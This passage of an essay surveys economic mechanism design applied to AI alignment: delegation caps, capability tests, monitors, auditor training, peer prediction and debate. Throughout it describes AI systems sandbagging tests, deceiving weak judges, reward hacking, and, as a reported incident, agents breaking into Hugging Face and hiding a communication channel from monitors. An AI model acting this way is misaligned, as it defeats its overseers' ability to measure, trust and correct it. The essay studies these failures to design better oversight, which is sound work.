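A less biased agent therefore gets a higher cap. Once the bias reaches one half, the agent always wants to spend at least 0.5, and the best cap leaves him no real choice. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, credits Holmström with the general result that an agent should get more discretion as his preferences get closer to the principal's.

The principal has to keep her word. If the agent picks a budget of 0.6, she can work out that the right budget is 0.35, and she will be tempted to reduce his budget to that amount. An agent who expected cuts would ask for more than he wanted, and she could no longer infer what he knew from his choice.

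She also has no reason to prohibit anything below the cap. If she banned budgets between 0.4 and 0.6, an agent who wanted 0.45 would choose 0.4, and one who wanted 0.55 would choose 0.6. Tanner's *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (2018) shows that such a gap leaves the average overspend unchanged but makes it more variable, which hurts a principal who minds one large error more than two small ones.

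An agent too biased to be useful for one decision may still be useful if the principal links two. Suppose he wants to overspend by the same large amount in two departments, whose right budgets are independent. If the principal limits each budget separately, her best option is to fix both at 0.5, which gives her a loss of 1/6. If she instead fixes the total at 1 and lets him divide it, his desire to overspend no longer matters, and he will use what he knows about which department needs more, reducing her loss to 1/12. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* finds that linking decisions remains valuable however large the bias.

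### What a system can hide and what it cannot fake

Holmström assumes that the principal knows how biased the agent is and what the agent can do. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, drop both assumptions. In their model, an AI system's type includes its preferences, the actions it can take, its beliefs about the world and the quality of the information it will receive. The designer knows every action that some system might be able to take, but not which of them this system can take.

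The designer first commits to a mechanism. The system then makes a report, which can be anything the designer observes before deciding how to treat the system, such as a test score, an interview answer, a request for approval or its conduct during a trial period. The designer responds with a recommended plan and a schedule of rewards. The system then learns something about the state of the world and acts. A reward of minus infinity represents a prohibition, so the same mathematics covers training rewards and permissions.

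Passing a test that requires solving a hard problem shows that a system has at least the ability needed to solve it, but failing does not show that it lacks that ability, since a system that can solve the problem can also fail to do so. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied evidence of this kind in 1986. Passing a test of preferences does not offer similar assurance, because a badly aligned system may be able to act like a well-aligned one during the test.

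Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. A system might do it because it understands how its score will affect its later treatment. Bergemann and colleagues point out that selection can produce a similar pattern even in systems that lack this understanding. If developers retrain the systems they catch misbehaving and keep the others, those they keep will include systems that misbehave only when oversight is weak.

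### Honesty and obedience

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the revelation principle from auction theory still holds. But an AI system acts as well as reports, so the designer must make it best for the system to both report its type honestly and follow the recommended plan. The designer can't treat lying and disobedience as separate problems, because a system that wouldn't gain from either alone may gain from combining them.

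Suppose that after a high test score the designer prohibits a dangerous action and recommends another that a capable system values at 5. After a low score, she recommends an action that the capable system would value at 3, and she does not prohibit the dangerous action because a less capable system cannot take it. A capable system that underperformed on the test and then followed the recommendation would lose 2, but if it underperformed and then took the dangerous action, which it values at 8, it would gain 3. The designer can prevent this by prohibiting the dangerous action whatever the score. She loses nothing by doing so when the system really is less capable, because it could not have taken the action anyway.

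Bergemann and colleagues also work out what behaviour a designer can produce with rewards that depend on the system's report and action but not on the state. The behaviour must meet two conditions, the first of which concerns what the system does after an honest report. Suppose the designer wants a maintenance system to repair a machine after a minor warning and replace it after a serious one, but only the system sees the warnings. After a minor warning, the system values replacement at 3 more than repair, so the designer must offer a reward of at least 3 for repairs. If it values replacement at 4 more after a serious warning, a reward of 3.5 for repairs produces both choices she wants. If it values replacement at only 2 more after a serious warning, any reward large enough to produce repairs after minor warnings will also produce them after serious ones.

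In general, the designer's plan fails if there is a cycle of signals in which the system would gain in total by taking, at each signal, the action meant for the next. Rewards cannot fix this because they cancel out around the cycle. The maintenance system need not agree with the designer about either warning, but a serious warning must make replacement sufficiently more attractive to it than a minor one does.

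The second condition applies the same test to reports, given that each type can make only some reports and that a type which misreports will then take whatever action suits it best. A violation requires a loop of types in which each can imitate the next and the last can imitate the first. If every system is strictly more or less capable than every other, no such loop exists, because less capable systems cannot imitate more capable ones. The designer can then reward capable systems for revealing what they can do, and no weaker system can claim the reward. This works only if the systems value the reward and she can make it large enough.

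A computer can quickly check whether suitable rewards exist for a given plan, but finding the best plan can be much harder. As in auctions, the system may also lie in some equilibria.

### When testing improves on a single rule

Bergemann and colleagues then consider a designer who can only permit or prohibit actions. As in the budget example, the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and her loss is the squared error. A system's ability is the highest action it can take. The designer does not know this ability, but she knows how bias varies with it, so an accurate test would also reveal the bias. She tests the system and then sets a cap that depends on the score.

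If a lower score brought a higher cap, a more capable system would underperform to get it. A scheme that elicits honest scores therefore can't lower the cap as scores rise. Whether this restriction leaves the principal worse off depends on whether more capable systems are more or less biased.

Suppose there are two equally likely systems, one able to take actions up to 0.9 and the other up to 1. One of the two has a bias of 0.1, for which the ideal cap is 0.9, and the other has a bias of 0.4, for which it is 0.6. The table compares the two ways of assigning these biases to the systems.

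| | More capable system is less biased | More capable system is more biased |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal cap after a low score | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Ideal cap after a high score | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average loss with full knowledge | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Average loss with tests | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| Average loss with one cap and no tests | 0.047 | 0.047 |

When the more capable system is less biased, it gains nothing by hiding its ability, and the less capable one cannot pass the harder test, so testing works as well as full knowledge. When the more capable system is more biased, it would underperform on the test to get the cap of 0.9. The designer's best option is then to give both systems the same cap, about 0.71, so testing doesn't help. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities.

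If bias first rises and then falls with ability, the best scheme gives systems of middling ability a common cap and the most capable systems a looser one. The most capable systems can prove their ability, which lets the designer infer that they are less biased. To find the best caps, the designer fits a curve to the squared biases as closely as possible without letting it rise with ability. Each system's cap is 1 minus the square root of the curve's value at its ability, subject to what the system can do.

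Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all publish safety policies that set stricter requirements for models whose measured capabilities are more dangerous. If stricter requirements mean fewer permissions, such a policy rewards a model for underperforming on the tests. This does not make the policies a mistake, because developers may have other evidence of what a system can do, and some requirements apply to the company's own security rather than to the system's freedom of action. But a low score is weak evidence that a capable system is safe if the system could have expected a high score to leave it worse off.

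The model also assumes that the designer knows whether bias rises or falls with ability. Nobody knows this about future AI systems, and she cannot learn it from tests of ability. She would need separate evidence about alignment to judge how useful those tests are.

The discouraging result holds only if the designer cannot offer rewards. In the example, the more capable, more biased system would accept a cap of 0.6 instead of 0.9 in return for a reward it valued at about 0.13. A weaker system could not claim the reward because it could not pass the test. But the designer would again need a reward that is safe to give.

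### The value of being sure about bias

Next, suppose that every system can take every action, so any system can imitate any other, and only the bias is unknown. Let *m* be the mean of the biases the designer thinks possible and *s* their standard deviation. The best cap is

1 − √(*m*² + *s*²)

provided that no possible bias is higher than the cap. Uncertainty therefore tightens the cap in the same way as a higher average bias. If *q* stands for *m*² + *s*² and the possible biases lie symmetrically around the mean, the designer's loss is

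*q* − (2/3)*q*^(3/2) − (2/3)(*m*³ + 3*ms*²)

A single cap does at least as well as any menu of permitted sets. The designer would like to give more biased systems lower caps, but those systems most want high caps, so they would never choose the option meant for them. Tanner proved nearly the same result in 2018, for any number of possible biases and a wider class of loss functions. Bergemann and colleagues do not cite that paper.

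Tanner also showed when a menu is better than a single rule. Suppose the principal's loss is the size of the error, not its square, and the agent's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. The best single rule permits actions from 0.1 to 0.7. She can do slightly better by letting the agent choose between two sets of permitted actions. One set runs from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.7, and the other runs from 0.4 to 0.69. The less biased agent takes the set with the gap because he values the low actions. The more biased agent values them little and accepts a slightly lower cap to avoid the gap. Regulators have offered such menus. For example, American regional telephone companies could choose between price caps and plans for sharing their earnings.

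A menu can also help if agents differ in how well they understand what they learn. *Optimal Sequential Delegation* (Kováč and Krähmer, 2013) studies an agent who privately knows how well he can interpret information that arrives later, and identifies when a menu is strictly better than a single permitted set. In the single-cap result of Bergemann and colleagues, by contrast, every system observes the state perfectly.

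Bergemann and colleagues use their formula to put a value on interpretability, by which they mean low variance in the designer's beliefs about bias. The table gives the designer's average loss with the best cap.

| Mean bias | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0154 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0332 | 0.0293 |
| 0.4 | 0.0726 | 0.0747 |

With a mean bias of 0.2, removing the uncertainty lets the designer raise the cap from about 0.78 to 0.8, and her loss falls from 0.033 to 0.029. Removing the uncertainty reduces her loss more when the mean bias is 0.1, because she gives a better-aligned system more freedom, so being wrong about it would do more harm. Either better alignment or greater certainty alone would justify a higher cap, and each increases the benefit of the other.

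With a mean bias of 0.4, certainty about the bias makes her slightly worse off. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5. Under the best common cap, she loses 0.087 if the bias is 0.5, little more than the 0.083 she would lose by using no AI at all, and only 0.058 if it is 0.3. The cap limits the damage from a high-bias system while leaving a low-bias one useful. In general, a small reduction in variance helps only if the cap is more than twice the mean bias, which is impossible once the mean bias exceeds one third.

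The designer would still benefit from knowing what a system wants. If she could find out whether the bias was 0.3 or 0.5, she would set the cap at 0.7 or 0.5 to match, and her average loss would fall from 0.073 to 0.069. Certainty makes her worse off only when it comes from a different training method that always produces a bias of 0.4. Bergemann and colleagues blur this distinction by listing probes and behavioural tests among the ways to reduce variance. Inspecting a system raises or lowers the designer's estimate of its bias but leaves the bias itself at 0.3 or 0.5.

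The formula is more useful for choosing between training methods. In one example, methods with a lower average bias are also less predictable. A designer who plans to give the system full discretion chooses a method with a mean bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. One who plans to set a cap accepts a standard deviation of about 0.20 to bring the mean down to 0.28. The designer should therefore choose the training and the restrictions together, treating the system's preferences as something training can influence, as Aghion and Tirole suggested for employees' preferences.

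### Designing for the worst case

All of these calculations use averages, so the designer needs a probability for every possible bias. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) contrasts averaging with a parallel research tradition that judges rules by the result they guarantee. Someone who suspects an AI system is hostile may prefer a guarantee, and two recent models provide one for AI systems and advisers that recommend actions to people.

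In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask how much information to give an AI system that either shares the designer's aims or has exactly opposite ones. Suppose 40% of patients need a risky treatment, and treating someone is worth 1 if they need it and −1 if they don't. Without further information, the designer treats nobody and gets 0. She then gives the system an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how that attribute relates to the need for treatment.

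In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the system reports this. She treats them and gets 0.4 per patient. A hostile system could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment but two thirds of the larger group do. This report is consistent with the known total of 40%, so she cannot catch the lie. She treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

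She can limit the damage by limiting how many patients the system can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute only separates 1% of them from the rest, a hostile system can cause at most 1% to be mistreated. The system's advice can also do correspondingly little good. This resembles a cap, but it restricts the information the system has instead of the actions it may take.

In a revised version, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) also let the designer set the share of each group that receives treatment. In the example, a limit of 40% would raise the worst case to −0.4. They prove that any further gain in the best case then requires an equal loss in the worst case, unless she can also limit how strongly the inputs predict success. A designer who weighs only these two extremes should therefore rely on the system as fully as possible if she gives more weight to the best case, and not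 at all if she gives more weight to the worst. This choice is all-or-nothing, unlike the gradual adjustment of a cap, because the designer allows for a system that wants to do as much harm as possible, whereas a system with a bias of 0.25 wants something only slightly different from what she wants.

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) considers a person who knows how likely her adviser is to be honest but assumes that a dishonest one will do his worst. Suppose the truth is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser knows which. She chooses a number between 0 and 1, and her loss is the squared error. If the adviser is honest 90% of the time and she always believes him, she could lose 0.1 on average. She does better to treat his report as 90% likely to be true and choose 0.9 or 0.1. Her worst-case average loss is then 0.09, compared with 0.25 without an adviser. In this example,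 the adviser is useful only if he is honest more than half the time.

In general, the best policy has the same form. She takes advice at face value if it would move her beliefs to a point inside a "trust region", which runs from 10% to 90% in the example. If the advice would move them further, she stops at the boundary. According to a conference abstract for *Robust Trust*, she gains nothing by committing to this policy in advance. Holmström's principal does need to commit, because she has to let the agent take actions she would like to overrule.

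Before choosing any limit, a person can ask whether to delegate at all. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that someone should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if learning the system's beliefs and values would lead her to share its preferences. Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose she thinks rain is as likely as not, while the system puts the chance at 60% when rain is coming and 40% when it isn't. She should let the system choose her bets on rain. At a price of 0.55 for a bet that pays 1, she would refuse, but the system buys only when it will rain. At a price of 0.9, the system always refuses, though she would buy if she knew its forecast was 60%. She would also refuse at that price if she decided alone, so delegating leaves her no worse off.

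Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable system may face different decisions from the ones a person would face, such as those in automated negotiations with very high stakes. A good record on everyday decisions would then be weak evidence of how the system would handle the new ones.

### What "AI preferences" means

It is odd to speak of a system's bias without knowing whether it wants anything. Bergemann and colleagues compare themselves to an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without knowing how bidders' brains work. They offer three ways to understand an AI system's preferences. One, the literal reading, is that its preferences are whatever training has reinforced. They admit this reading leaves the preferences obscure, because a model learns first from predicting text and then from a complicated series of rewards.

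The second reading treats preferences as just a compact description of consistent choices. In one study, GPT's choices often passed economists' standard tests of consistency, and in another, models' choices became more consistent as the models grew. The third reading treats the maximising agent as a benchmark that competition will push AI systems towards, since an inconsistent system would lose money to others.

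The second reading is enough for Holmström's cap. The calculation assumes only that a system, whatever it wants, overshoots by 0.25 when it can and otherwise takes the nearest permitted action. The results about testing also assume that the system behaves as though its score mattered to it, whether through foresight or past selection. A system that did its best on every test would reveal its ability under any scheme, so the designer could give the more biased system the lower cap after all.

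Consistency is also a demanding assumption. Bergemann and colleagues accept that a system's measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and suggest applying their results to one prompt at a time. A developer who sets a cap after testing would then need to know that the bias she measured under the test prompts will be the same under her customers' prompts.

### The research agenda behind the model

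Bergemann and colleagues received a grant from the Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The Alignment Project's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* describes a fund of over £15 million backed by governments, companies and philanthropists. An organisation that works on alignment is asking economists for help, which suggests that the two fields share some questions.

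UK AISI's agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, also identifies gaps in the economics. It lists Holmström's delegation model and Carroll's theorem on fixed shares among the tools that might help. But one question it raises is which mechanism would be best if an AI system might commit sabotage, a possibility Carroll's theorem excludes by assumption. It also notes that economists rarely study an informed party whose preferences others can modify in response to its actions. An AI system that knows it is in training might act to avoid being changed.

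The 2026 model makes some progress on the first problem. A designer who lists the permitted actions prohibits even forms of sabotage she has not thought of. But she must be sure that the permitted actions are safe in combination and that the system cannot get around the prohibition. On the second problem, the interpretability model lets the designer choose between training methods, but the system does nothing to influence the bias it ends up with.

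### Who may change the rules

Lynne Kiesling, an economist who works on electricity markets, praised the paper on her site Knowledge Problem but found two things missing, the first of which is feedback. The designer sets a rule once, using fixed beliefs, whereas a thermostat keeps comparing the temperature with a target and correcting the difference. Kiesling wrote after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. She describes how they had turned an internal software tool into a hidden communications channel and coordinated for about three months before the people monitoring them understood what was happening. A test before release would not correct a problem that developed afterwards.

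Kiesling's alternative comes from electricity grids on which household devices bid for power every few minutes. If their combined demand is too high, the price rises and some of them use less. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households on Washington State's Olympic Peninsula, those on real-time prices saved 27% on their bills, and peak demand fell by 15 to 17%.

Bergemann and colleagues concede that their framework is static. They note that it can treat a whole sequence of actions as a single choice, but that a designer who revises the mechanism as she learns would need a different theory. She would face a new version of the sandbagging problem, because a system that expected good work to bring tighter limits later would have a reason to underperform.

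The electricity trial is encouraging evidence for feedback, but household devices are an easy case because they do not try to alter the auction, and a few minutes of excess demand can usually be corrected. One commenter objected that AI agents could do irreversible damage between rounds of bidding. Feedback helps only if the system's mistakes are small enough to survive and people can detect them in time.

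The second missing element is an account of who may change the rules when circumstances change. Kiesling draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources over long periods. The electricity markets have an operator with the power to revise their rules, meters that monitor use, and larger penalties for worse offences. Bergemann and colleagues include only "the designer", who already has the right to make every decision.

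This criticism is harder to answer by extending the model. A cap of 0.75 is right for a bias of 0.25, but somebody will have to lower it if the bias turns out to be 0.4. The system would prefer the higher cap, so it has a reason to influence whoever decides. Grossman and Hart's theory of control rights addresses who should hold the power to revise a rule, but it relies on courts to enforce that allocation of power. In the 2026 model, the designer can prohibit attempts to interfere with the cap, but only by assuming that the prohibition will hold.

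## Overseeing the overseer

A cap on an AI system's actions works only if somebody enforces it, and the enforcer has interests too. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) asked what this means for designing institutions. The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over a wife because the guards were no more trustworthy than she was. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

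### The intended game and the true game

Hurwicz argued that a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy, does not enforce itself, though economists sometimes say it does. The definition compares only the moves that the rules allow, which he called legal strategies. His "true game" includes every move people are able to make, legal or not, and what actually happens when they make it. In Vickrey's auction, the legal strategies are sealed bids, and the best of them is to bid truthfully. But in the true game a bidder might do better by bribing the auctioneer to throw away the strongest rival bids, which would lower the price she pays if she wins.

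In Hurwicz's account, enforcement succeeds when illegal strategies are less attractive than legal ones in the true game. He did not require obedience to be the best choice regardless of what others do, because a normally law-abiding person may see no advantage in obeying when everyone else is cheating.

Enforcement usually needs guards, who may need guards of their own, and so on without end. Hurwicz thought this regress could stop in several ways. Some devices need no guardian, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials, whom he called intervenors, are honest by conviction and can discipline others. Elected supervisors answer to voters, who suffer from bad enforcement and can vote them out. Three guards can also watch each other in a circle, if being watched is enough to keep a guard honest.

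Self-interest can sometimes do the same job. In one of Hurwicz's examples, the staff of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials broke up the scheme with a sting operation that advanced their own careers. The example is only partly encouraging, because several layers of supervisors had already joined the scheme. Hurwicz accepted that a society may be unable to enforce some rules at all, and suggested Prohibition as an example.

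### Why heavier penalties may not help

The standard economic model of enforcement comes from *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968). An offender compares the gain from an offence with the chance and size of the punishment. The public chooses how severe the punishment should be and how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of catching him.

Suppose a factory gains 100 by dumping waste and faces a fine of 400 if caught. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected fine is 80 and the factory dumps. If the chance rises to 30%, the expected fine is 120 and it stops. Raising the fine to 600 instead has the same effect without extra inspections, so severe penalties seem like a cheaper way to deter dumping.

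This assumes inspections happen at the planned rate. Suppose instead that an inspector decides each day whether to visit. A visit costs her 10 and earns her a bonus of 50 if she finds dumping, so she goes only if the chance of dumping is at least 20%. If the factory always dumped, she would always visit and it would stop, but then she would stop visiting and it would start again. In the only equilibrium, the factory dumps 20% of the time and she visits 25% of the time, which makes the expected fine 100.

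If the fine doubles to 800, a visit one day in eight is enough to offset the factory's gain, so the inspector visits half as often. Dumping stays at 20%, because at that rate a visit is just worth her while. Doubling her bonus to 100 would reduce dumping to 10%. If the government could commit her to visiting slightly more than 25% of the time, it could stop the dumping altogether with the original fine. Becker's model therefore suits a government that can make such a commitment, and one that can't should focus more on the inspector's incentives.

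### Training a solver and its auditor

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, applied this reasoning to a pair of AI models. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to challenge each answer. Let *g* be the solver's gain from misbehaving and *F* what it loses if the auditor catches it. The auditor earns *R* for a catch, pays *k* for each audit and loses a further *z* for a false alarm. In equilibrium,

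chance of an audit = *g*/*F*

chance of good behaviour = (*R* − *k*)/(*R* + *z*)

The factory example is the case with no cost for false alarms. The penalty *F* appears only in the first formula, so increasing it reduces auditing and leaves the solver's behaviour unchanged. People want a well-behaved solver and few audits, but this is not an equilibrium as long as the solver is tempted at all, because the auditor stops auditing when there is nothing to find.

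Agarwal and colleagues mean only that training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, not that language models think about penalties as a criminal might. This departs from Becker, whose theory, as FindLaw explains, holds preferences fixed and attributes changes in behaviour to changes in the risks and rewards. Training instead changes the agent, and agents that learn gradually may circle around the equilibrium without settling there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjusted the rewards during training to keep the models near the outcome people want, even though it is not an equilibrium.

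In their experiment, both roles went to a coding model from the Qwen family with seven billion parameters. The solver wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor wrote one test that it expected the program to fail, or raised no objection. The researchers then ran the program against the benchmark's own tests and gave each outcome a value:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no objection | 1.0 |
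| Wrong program, auditor catches it | 0.5 |
| Solver declines to answer | 0.1 |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, auditor misses it | −1.0 |

These values measured success but were not used as training rewards. After each of 80 rounds, a controller picked the next round's rewards from eight options, favouring those that had led to high values while still trying the others.

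The researchers count every wrong program as a hallucination. On held-out problems, the adaptive method cut the hallucination rate from 61.9% to 28.6% of all attempts and refusals combined. Three comparison methods, two with fixed rewards and one that trained only the solver, ended between 59.8% and 62.2%, so the adaptive method's final rate was 52% lower than the best of them. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, its rate was 56.75%, 32% lower than the 84% of a pair trained with a fixed reward for correctness.

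Part of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptively trained solver was right more often when it did answer, but it solved fewer problems in total than the solver with the fixed reward. It also did worse there than the model the researchers started from, judged by their own scale of values. They ran each method only once. The experiment is good evidence that changing the rewards during training can change how the pair behaves, but weaker evidence that the result is what a user would want on new problems.

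### Agents that report on each other

The auditor in that experiment could test its suspicions by running code. When no such test exists, a designer can still compare reports from several agents. Bergemann and colleagues, whose single-agent model concerned tests and caps, also study this case.

In a concrete version of one of their examples, two AI systems inspect a software update. Half of all updates are safe, and for these both systems see a green light. The other half are faulty, and for these one system, equally likely to be either one, sees a warning while the other sees a green light. Both systems want to release every update, but the designer wants to release only the safe ones.

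A system that sees a warning knows that the other one has a green light. A system that sees a green light thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other one does too. The designer uses this difference in beliefs to score each report against the other system's report:

| | Other reports green | Other reports warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports green** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Reports warning** | 1 | −1 |

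If the other system is honest, a system with a green light has an expected score of 5/9 for reporting it and 1/3 for inventing a warning. A system with a warning has an expected score of 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Honesty raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases. The designer also subtracts whatever the systems would gain from a release, so that only the scores matter, and prohibits every action except the one she wants.

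Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer can produce any feasible behaviour in this way if no two types of the same agent hold the same beliefs about the other agents. They compare the result to a theorem about auctions that Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved in 1988. If bidders' values are correlated, a seller can make each bidder in effect bet on the others' values, and can set the bets so that bidders keep no profit on average, whereas in Myerson's auction she had to leave some profit to bidders with high values. Real bidders might refuse such bets or go bankrupt. Bergemann and colleagues argue that the idea suits AI systems better because rewards for them can be free and unlimited.

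The rewards may need to be very large, however. If types also differ in what they want, the designer must multiply the scores by at least *M*/*d*, where *M* is the largest difference between the types' payoffs and *d* is the squared distance between their beliefs. With *M* equal to 1, the beliefs in the example require a factor of 4.5. If one type put the chance that the other system had a green light at 50% and another put it at 51%, the factor would be 5,000. The designer would also have to know these beliefs precisely enough to tell them apart. Haichuan Wang and colleagues capped their rewards, even though very large ones cost nothing, because strong rewards encouraged models to game the score.

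In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested a related method, called peer prediction, that does not require the designer to know anyone's beliefs. A separate "expert" model estimates how likely one participant was to give its answer, first without seeing a second participant's answer and then after seeing it. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If its answer raises the estimate from 20% to 60%, it scores log 3, or about 1.1. If its answer lowers the estimate to 10%, it scores about −0.7. The reasoning is that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, while someone who made a mistake is no help in predicting the right answer.

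Qiu and colleagues note that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone starts from the same beliefs about how answers are related, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff. They also prove that honesty remains close to an equilibrium without shared beliefs if there are many participants and experts from the same population, because a participant then gains little from a lie that exploits one expert's opinions.

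The method was tested on a model with eight billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive. Retraining the model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score restored most of the lost truthfulness, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a language model as a judge worked less well, even when the judge had seven billion parameters.

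In a separate comparison, judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction resisted deception better as the size gap grew, including when it exceeded a hundredfold. A small expert can apparently tell which answers help it predict other answers without recognising the right one.

A designer can also make agents discipline each other through their actions. Suppose two systems each choose a number that should match the same target, but one is biased 0.3 too high and the other 0.3 too low. Without intervention, each misses by 0.3. If the designer fines each of them 4.5 times the square of the difference between their choices, both move towards the middle and end up only 0.03 from the target. Bergemann and colleagues prove that stronger penalties can make the error as small as the designer likes. They extend the method to biases that are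 not equal and opposite, as long as the designer knows how one bias depends on the other. But if both systems were biased 0.3 too high, as two copies of one model may well be, their choices would match, so they would pay no fine and still miss by 0.3.

### How much power to give a weak monitor

Developers can also put a weaker but better-understood system in charge of a stronger one. In Bergemann and colleagues' model of this arrangement, the right action is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the human's loss is the squared error. The strong system sees the right action but has a bias. The weak monitor cannot see it, but knows the strong system's bias, perhaps from reading its reasoning. The monitor's own bias is 0.1 in this example.

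The human can give the monitor one of three powers. It can approve the strong system or replace it with a fixed action of 0.5. It can choose which actions to permit. Or it can set the strong system's rewards. The table gives the human's average loss:

| Strong system's bias | Approval | Choice of permitted actions | Control of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.010 |

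When the strong system has a bias of 0.3, the human would do better to reject it and take a fixed action, which would lose her 0.083. The monitor approves it anyway, because the system overshoots the monitor's own preferred action by only 0.2. If the monitor can choose the permitted actions, it sets a cap of 0.9, although the human would have chosen 0.7. If the monitor controls rewards, it deducts 0.4 from the strong system's reward for each unit by which the system raises its action. The system then overshoots the human's preferred action by 0.1, as the monitor wants, and the human loses 0.1², or 0.01.

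With more power, the monitor can correct the strong system more precisely, but it corrects towards its own preference. If the strong system is unbiased, the monitor's interference only makes things worse. In this example, the human should give the monitor approval power if the chance that the strong system has the bias of 0.3 is below about 9%. She should let the monitor choose the permitted actions if the chance is between 9% and 12%, and give it control of rewards if the chance is higher.

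Bergemann and colleagues then find a way to use the monitor's knowledge without giving in to its bias. The human writes a menu with one reward schedule for each bias the strong system might have, and the monitor picks from it. If the strong system's bias is 0.3 and the monitor picks honestly, the schedule's penalty exactly cancels the bias, and the strong system chooses the right action. But a monitor with a bias of 0.1 would rather claim that the strong system's bias is 0.2, because the strong system would then overshoot by 0.1, as the monitor prefers.

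The human prevents this by adding two extreme actions, such as 1.6 and −0.6, to every schedule. She sets their rewards so that the strong system takes 1.6 only when it would like to go above 1, and −0.6 only when it would like to go below 0. If the monitor chooses honestly, the strong system takes neither action. If the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, the strong system takes the monitor's favourite action 90% of the time. In the other 10%, when the right action is above 0.9, it takes 1.6. This is so bad for the monitor that its average loss is 0.030, compared with 0.010 if it is honest. The −0.6 action similarly deters the monitor from overstating the bias.

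The human needs to know only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias. If the limit is 0.1, the upper extreme must be above about 1.56. If the limit is 1, it must be above 3.73. However, the monitor must know the strong system's bias exactly. If it honestly misjudges that bias by 0.05, the strong system takes an extreme action 5% of the time, and the human loses about 0.022 on average. A mistake can therefore produce a result that nobody wanted, as with coal and nuclear power in Maskin's fuel table. The menu also works only if the monitor dislikes extreme results, so it would not deter a monitor that wanted to cause damage.

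### A critic and a weaker judge

When developers train a strong model on a weaker model's verdicts, they give a weak monitor control of the rewards. The strong model may then learn to produce answers the judge rates highly instead of doing the task well. One remedy is debate, in which a second model argues against the first before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested debate at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

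The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to write solutions and to criticise them. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and was not trained. It voted eight times on whether each solution had the right answer. The reward for writing the solution was the share of votes in its favour, and the reward for criticising it was the remaining share. The researchers had an answer key but, except in one comparison run, used it only to measure the results.

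Without a critic, the writer's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the writer's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training directly on the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

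Debate worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 50 to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge tended to favour. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will exploit the judge by default. But a short limit also prevents a critic from properly explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning, a single critique protected it less well. Letting the writer reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level of debate with the normal judge.

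Rewards also overrode instructions in the experiment. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, but because critics earned more when the judge rejected a solution, these critics became as adversarial as those told to attack. The same effect was helpful when the researchers told writers to give wrong answers, because the writers learned in training to ignore the order and solve the problems. An economist would expect both results. But when the researchers rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured, it learned only slowly, so a good incentive did not guarantee that the critic could do the job.

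### When to ask and when to check

Having a critic review every answer is practical in training, but people cannot check every step an AI system takes once it is deployed. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or check. The human can correct an action only if the AI asks and the human checks.

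In their main version, both players receive the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for checking. In one experiment the penalties were 50, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose a step has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and that a check would prevent the harm. The average shared rewards are then:

| | Human trusts | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| **AI acts** | −5 | −5.1 |
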